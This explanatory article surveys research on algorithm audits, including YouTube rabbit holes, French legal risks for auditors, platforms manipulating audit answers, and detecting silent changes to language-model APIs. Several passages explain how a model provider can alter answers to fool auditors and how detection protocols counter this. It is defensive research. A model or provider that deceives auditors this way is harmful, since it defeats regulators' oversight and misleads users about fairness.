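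The proportion drifts up or down by chance until it reaches zero or ten out of ten. It then never changes, because a user whose history contains only B receives only B. Users who start with ten random videos end up in the rabbit hole one time in ten, which is exactly B's share of the catalogue. The recommender therefore splits users into those who see only B and those who never see it, but does not promote B overall.

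Two users in the same rabbit hole can tell by comparing their feeds. If each receives 50 recommendations from the 100 videos in B, about half of them will be the same. Two users outside it draw from the other 900 videos and share about one in 18. Someone inside and someone outside share none. The researchers therefore look for unusually similar recommendations using cosine similarity, which in this model is the proportion of videos that two lists have in common.

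The second experiment applied the idea to YouTube. The researchers chose 25 channels: five for children, five from mainstream media and fifteen from three right-wing categories that an earlier study had labelled by hand. In each of 5,438 runs, a bot started with a video from one of these channels and then watched whatever YouTube played next. A standard clustering program then grouped the channels by the recommendations the bots received.

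With three clusters, the program largely separated children's, media and right-wing channels, but it notably placed VICE News with the right-wing channels and an inactive right-wing channel with the media. The clusters and the hand labels agreed on whether two channels belonged together for 88 per cent of pairs, a measure called the Rand index. An adjusted version of the index, on which chance agreement scores about zero, gave 0.75.

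The match was much weaker when the three right-wing categories remained separate, with the adjusted index never exceeding 0.32. Le Merrer and colleagues take this as a sign of one larger rabbit hole spanning all three. That is possible, but runs of five videos are too short to show that anyone gets trapped. They mainly show that YouTube gives similar recommendations to bots that started in similar places.

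The researchers also measured how quickly a bot left the mainstream, which they defined by the recommendations YouTube shows to new users. They set the limit so that 95 per cent of new users' feeds fell inside it. Almost all the bots that started with a children's video or with the technology magazine *Wired* left after one video. Among bots that started with the alt-right channel The Golden One, only about 45 per cent had left after two videos.

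Le Merrer and colleagues suspect that YouTube avoids playing extreme videos automatically and steers viewers back to more ordinary ones. The result also shows that their measure doesn't distinguish harmful feeds from harmless ones. A feed full of nursery rhymes is far from the welcome page, but few people would worry about it as they would about one full of extremist videos. An auditor or regulator would still have to decide which rabbit holes matter, and how similar two feeds must be to count as one.

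The bots are another limitation because they watched each video for about five minutes and followed autoplay, whereas people search, skip and choose among recommendations. The researchers accepted this because more realistic bots would make a standard measurement harder to define and repeat.

### Audits in a French court

Such studies can also get their authors into legal trouble. YouTube's terms of service, for instance, forbid automated access except in specific situations. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) asked what risks an outside auditor takes and whether a court would accept the findings. Ronan Pons is a jurist at universities in Toulouse and Ottawa, and the paper mostly concerns French civil procedure. The three divide audits into two types, "Bobby" and "Sherlock".

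A Bobby audit checks a precise rule, like a police officer looking for badly parked cars. If a travel site says it lists flights by price, an auditor can run searches, and a single expensive flight listed above a cheaper one proves a violation. Finding no violation is weaker evidence, because nobody can try every possible search. After 300 random searches without a violation, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 per cent of searches break the rule.

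Many rules are also too vague for a Bobby audit. A program can check that a site shows no advertisements to users who give their age as under nine, but it can't as easily check that the site shows them no "shocking" videos.

A Sherlock audit is more like a detective's investigation. If the travel site says only that it sorts flights by "relevance", the auditor collects many rankings and uses them to build a surrogate, a local model that imitates the site's algorithm. The auditor then examines the surrogate for hidden preferences, such as a bias towards one airline. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, once had such a bias and systematically put competitors' flights on the second page. Sherlock audits usually need more queries and more human work, and their conclusions can be no more reliable than the surrogate.

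The legal risk depends first on who the auditor is. A regulator has legal powers, and a company can give an auditor permission by contract, but an independent researcher usually has neither. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive does little to help, because it protects people who learn of a breach through their work, and most outside researchers have no working relationship with the platform.

The simpler Bobby audit can be the riskier one because it uses existing data, which may be personal. To test a service that matches applicants with jobs, for example, an auditor might submit real CVs from the web without their owners' consent. Breaches of European data protection law can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of revenue. Under French criminal law, collecting personal data by unfair or unlawful means can also lead to up to five years in prison. A Sherlock auditor can avoid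 much of this risk by inventing the data, but that does not solve the problem of unauthorised access.

An auditor who wants to go to court must also have a personal interest in the case, for example because an algorithm refused them a loan. French civil courts normally reject evidence that a party obtained illegally or unfairly, but Le Merrer and colleagues write that a judge may accept it if the claimant had no other way to support the claim and the infringement was proportionate. An auditor who could have used a less intrusive method therefore has a weaker case.

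A court that admits audit evidence must still decide how much weight to give it. Le Merrer and colleagues argue that a Bobby finding should count as much as the same evidence collected manually, because a person can repeat it by hand. No court had yet ruled on a Sherlock audit. The researchers compare its uncertain status to that of DNA, which is strong evidence in a paternity case but often only part of the evidence in a criminal trial.

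The Twitter study contains both stronger and weaker evidence. Anyone could have confirmed by hand that a particular account was missing from a search. But the argument that a bug was not the cause relies on statistics from many accounts, and a judge would have to decide how far to trust them.

The three authors hoped that the Digital Services Act, then still a proposal, would remove some of this uncertainty. It provided for national coordinators that users could complain to and for yearly independent audits of very large platforms, but it gave outside auditors no legal protection of their own. The EU adopted the act in October 2022. Leerssen, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues that it matters for shadow bans in particular, because users can see when a platform deletes a post or suspends an account but often cannot tell when it has made them harder to find.

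## Current work on audits that platforms may manipulate, and public views

Most of Le Merrer's recent work concerns manipulated audits, in which a platform gives the auditor different answers than it gives ordinary users. His earlier paper on the bouncer problem showed that a platform's explanations prove little by themselves. In the newer papers, he studies what an auditor can still guarantee if the decisions themselves may be false.

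*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report of a platform manipulating what regulators saw. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the searches that Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its Ad Library, a public search tool, and removed the advertisements those searches would turn up. The search results then looked cleaner than the platform as a whole.

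Most of the papers measure fairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions. If a bank approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the gap is 0.15. With a sample this small, the margin of error is about 0.14, even if the bank is honest. More queries would narrow the margin, but they don't help if the bank gives ordinary customers different answers from those it gives the auditor.

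### Why flexible models are harder to audit

In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues found that how hard a model is to audit under manipulation depends on the type of model. Augustin Godinot was then working at both Inria and PEReN, the French government service that gives regulators technical expertise on digital platforms, and defended a doctorate in February 2026. The other authors were Trédan, Camilla Penzo of PEReN and François Taïani of the University of Rennes.

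In their scenario, the platform tells the auditor what type of model it uses, such as decision trees. It may replace the model after the audit, but only with one of the same type that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. Yan and Zhang had earlier suggested that an auditor who knows the model type could use fewer queries by choosing them carefully.

Suppose the bank has 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, and the auditor queries 100 of each with the results above. If the model is flexible enough to produce any combination of answers, the auditor knows nothing about the other 1,800 people. The true gap could be as high as 0.915, if the bank approves all the remaining men and none of the remaining women, or as low as −0.885 in the opposite case. The width of this range, 1.8, depends only on how many men and women the auditor queries, not on which ones, so no strategy for choosing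 queries can beat random sampling. Godinot and colleagues prove this and extend the result to models that can fit any set of audit answers while remaining mostly accurate elsewhere.

They then tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small trees. The three datasets covered exam results for 395 students, reoffending by 6,172 defendants and the incomes of 22,268 adults. For each of 500 model settings, the researchers audited a random 10 per cent of the data and estimated how much the gap could still change.

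They compared this range with model capacity, which is how freely a type of model can fit arbitrary answers. They measured capacity using Rademacher complexity, which involves labelling the data with coin tosses and checking how well the best model of that type can reproduce the labels. A score of 0 means the model does no better than chance, and 1 means it fits the labels perfectly.

The range grew with capacity on all three datasets. It came close to its maximum on the student and income data, but the effect was weaker on the reoffending data, where no model scored above 0.2. On the two larger datasets, linear models and perceptrons left the auditor with little uncertainty. The most accurate settings were also mostly easy to audit, which helps audits of honest platforms. But the hardest settings to audit usually reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent, so an auditor can't count on a platform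 to avoid them.

### What an auditor can add

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor who can't rely on a platform's answers alone, and who has privately collected cases with known correct answers to compare them with. The auditor checks whether the platform's decisions are fair and whether they match the correct answers about as well as a good model's would.

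Suppose the auditor's records show that 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women should get a loan. Decisions that approve men and women at the same rate must then disagree with the records for at least 15 of the 200 people, or 7.5 per cent. If the auditor tolerates 8 per cent disagreement, there is almost no room for a model's ordinary mistakes, and altered answers will probably exceed the limit. If the task is hard and the auditor has to tolerate 20 per cent, altered answers will probably pass. The check detects nothing when the records show no gap between men and women. It also fails if the platform knows the records, so they must stay private.

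In the same example, a bank that really does approve men and women equally would also disagree with the records for 7.5 per cent of people, and might look dishonest. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues exclude such false accusations by assuming that an honest platform always stays within the limit. A regulator would have to set the limit high enough to make that true, which would make manipulation harder to detect.

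The researchers tested the method on employment data from Minnesota, comparing racial groups, and on celebrity photographs, comparing men and women. For recognising smiles, the unfairness that could go undetected fell to zero as the audit grew towards 5,000 queries. In the other three cases, some unfairness remained undetectable however large the audit. The paper was a spotlight at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

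The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues, on which Le Merrer is not an author, reduces the auditor's need for private records by hiding the auditor's questions from the platform. In a balanced audit of 400 people, altering two answers can change the gap by 0.01. An auditor who knows the right answer for 20 of the 400 has about a 10 per cent chance of noticing. In the new protocol, the platform must label a much larger set of people, and the auditor collects only some of the answers, using a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval. The platform can't see which answers the auditor collects, so it would have to alter far more of them to hide the same gap, which makes detection more likely. The protocol requires a regulator with the power to impose it.

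#### Comparing two sources

The auditor can also compare the official audit interface with what ordinary users see. Researchers did this for TikTok during the 2024 European elections and found significant discrepancies. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, since rewritten), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues worked out how to make the comparison when the two sources do not record exactly the same information. For example, the audit interface may record an applicant's gender, while the public site shows only a name.

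In their experiment on US census data, a program that guessed gender from names was right 94.2 per cent of the time. In 127 comparisons, an honest platform would produce about seven mismatches by chance, and the auditor would become suspicious at around a dozen. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, the test detected manipulation 70 per cent of the time. The method depends most on the second source being genuine. The auditor must also know the program's error rate from independent data, because a platform that supplied the figure could overstate it and pass off manipulation as ordinary error.

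Here the auditor measured fairness by a ratio instead of a gap, using the American rule that one group's approval rate should be at least 80 per cent of the other's. The bank in the example would fail, since its approval rates of 45 and 60 per cent give a ratio of 75 per cent. It would pass under the gap limit of 0.2 used in some of the other papers, because its gap is 0.15. A regulator's choice of measure can therefore decide the verdict even without manipulation.

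#### Cooperation between auditors

Platforms often limit the number of queries, so auditors can gain by sharing answers. For example, an auditor studying gender collects answers that are also useful to one studying race. In *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration*, de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues (2024) simulated this sharing with census, credit and criminal-justice data. When two auditors pooled their answers, the average error fell by 17.4 to 24.6 per cent. Doubling a random sample would reduce it by about 29 per cent, so pooling gave the auditors most of the possible benefit.

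Planning the queries together could make the overall estimate less reliable. Five auditors who each study one yes-or-no attribute divide the population into 32 groups. If they send the same number of queries to each group, even a very large group gets only 3 per cent of them. On the census data, five auditors did worse than four for this reason. The theory assumes that the attributes are independent, which is rarely true of, say, age and marital status. The simulations also used the outcomes recorded in the datasets in place of a platform's answers, so they did not test cooperation against manipulation.

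In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied audits in which some auditors are dishonest. Kermarrec, but not Le Merrer, is a co-author. The auditors share only counts of decisions, to protect the people in their data. When these counts were simply pooled, two dishonest auditors out of 22 were enough to make a language model with a gap of 0.23 look fair. The researchers' defence gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent over time. With it, no moderately or very unfair model passed, even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest. Nearly fair models remained the hardest to judge. The researchers assume that dishonest auditors don't coordinate and that the platform can't recognise audit queries.

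#### Audits with the platform's help

By contrast, *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the platform cooperates honestly. It starts from the problem that an outside auditor often doesn't know who uses the service. The researchers trained a model to predict incomes in California, where the model's gap between men and women was 0.01. Auditing it with people from other states gave an average error of 0.13.

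Under P2NIA, the platform sends the auditor a protected dataset that includes the model's decisions. It either generates artificial records or adds random noise to real ones. The auditor knows the noise level and can correct for it. Suppose the platform flips each decision with 20 per cent probability. The bank's approval rates of 60 and 45 per cent would appear as 56 and 47 per cent, a gap of 0.09. Flipping shrinks any gap to 60 per cent of its size, so the auditor divides by 0.6 to recover the original gap of 0.15.

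On two sets of US census data, P2NIA gave much more accurate estimates than a black-box audit. The black-box audit was a rather weak baseline, though, because its auditor invented people by choosing each attribute at random. The main tests also used privacy protection so weak that, by the paper's formula, it changes a yes-or-no entry only about once in 22,000 times. Stronger protection made the estimates less accurate. The scheme also gives the auditor no way to tell whether the platform labelled the data with the model that its customers use.

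### Detecting changes in language models

Even a sound audit is of little use once the platform replaces the model it tested. Most customers send queries to language models through an API, a software interface, and providers can change the model behind it without telling them. Sometimes providers don't notice a fault themselves. In 2025, bugs at Anthropic degraded some of Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them.

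In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Timothée Chauvin, Le Merrer, Taïani and Trédan first developed a method that reads the probabilities behind a model's answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers send the letter "x", request one token and record the log probabilities returned. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages ten responses and tests whether the average has moved by more than chance would explain.

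The method detected changes as small as a single step of further training (fine-tuning) on one example. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the two other methods. The team also monitored 189 real endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months. But only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for model access, return the probabilities the method needs.

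Their next method, B3IT, needs only the text of the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) presented it at ICML in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. It relies on temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the most probable token, but for some inputs two tokens are practically tied. The model then switches between them across repeated queries, and even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

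B3IT works as follows:

1. The auditor sends many short random inputs, three times each, and keeps those that get more than one answer. These are the border inputs.
2. The auditor sends five of them 50 times each, to record the normal mix of answers.
3. At each later check, the auditor sends each of the five inputs three times and compares the answers with the record.

Using several inputs makes false alarms rare. If ties are exact, an unchanged model gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time on one input, but does so on all five inputs only about once in a thousand checks.

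On nine small open models, B3IT scored 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and cost $2.20 a year. The best rival that also used only text scored 0.88 and cost $67. Among 131 commercial endpoints, 78 per cent had at least one border input. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The provider Together AI had announced one of these changes, the replacement of a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

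B3IT does not show whether a change is harmful, or whether it affects the model or only the hardware. *KBF* (2026) points out that B3IT also compares an endpoint with its own past, so it can't show whether customers were getting the advertised model to begin with. A regulator would mainly use it to tell when an earlier audit may no longer apply.

B3IT received some of its funding from PACMAM, a four-year French national research agency project on monitoring and auditing models, and some from FANG, a research chair in the SequoIA artificial-intelligence cluster. Le Merrer advertises a postdoctoral position for FANG. His own team, ARTISHAU, dates from 2024. A public register marks it as closed, but his home page still names it.

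### The dispute over black-box access

Le Merrer generalizes from this work in the slides of his talk *Antagonistic audits of AIs*. He argues that a platform's goals can conflict with an audit's, and that black-box audits are "compromised" without further conditions. The remedies above are examples of such conditions, since each gives the auditor something beyond the platform's answers.

He also calls the capacity of language models "a major problem" for audits. He makes this point alongside a remark about the AIs that watch over other AIs in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. His concern about capacity follows naturally from the 2024 theorem, but that paper's experiments covered only small models that make yes-or-no decisions. How much harder language models are to audit remains to be measured.

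Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, defended black-box auditing in 2024. The method has a good practical case. Discrimination often shows in who gets a loan or a job, and an auditor can measure this without understanding the code. Outsiders can also run a black-box audit without the company's permission, as Le Merrer and his colleagues did with Twitter, whereas a company can block an audit that requires inside access.

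Godinot and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for regulators, who can demand more. They argue that regulators should either get more than black-box access or require certificates, proofs of fairness that the platform produces and the auditor can check with little effort. Casper and colleagues made a similar case that year in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. As of late 2026, some evaluators have closer access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for six staff of the nonprofit METR (*An update on independent evaluators*), and in November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

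Le Merrer's question would remain even with inside access, because an auditor who has examined a model in detail must still establish that it is the one the public uses. Outsiders can do a good job of checking what users receive, so the two kinds of audit complement each other more than the dispute suggests.

### Public roles

Le Merrer has also advised the Direction générale des Entreprises, the French economy ministry's department for business, although his home page gives no details of this work. He organised a workshop on black-box algorithms in 2019 and later co-organised another on algorithm audits. In January 2025 he appeared on the podcast *Data Skeptic* to discuss the mistakes language models make when they describe graphs, the mathematical objects he had studied since his doctorate.

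His roles at the Société Informatique de France and in the Breton free-software association concern computing more broadly. He is also involved in ERX, a vending machine that uses AI to make decisions and is meant to get people to question how much freedom such decisions leave them.
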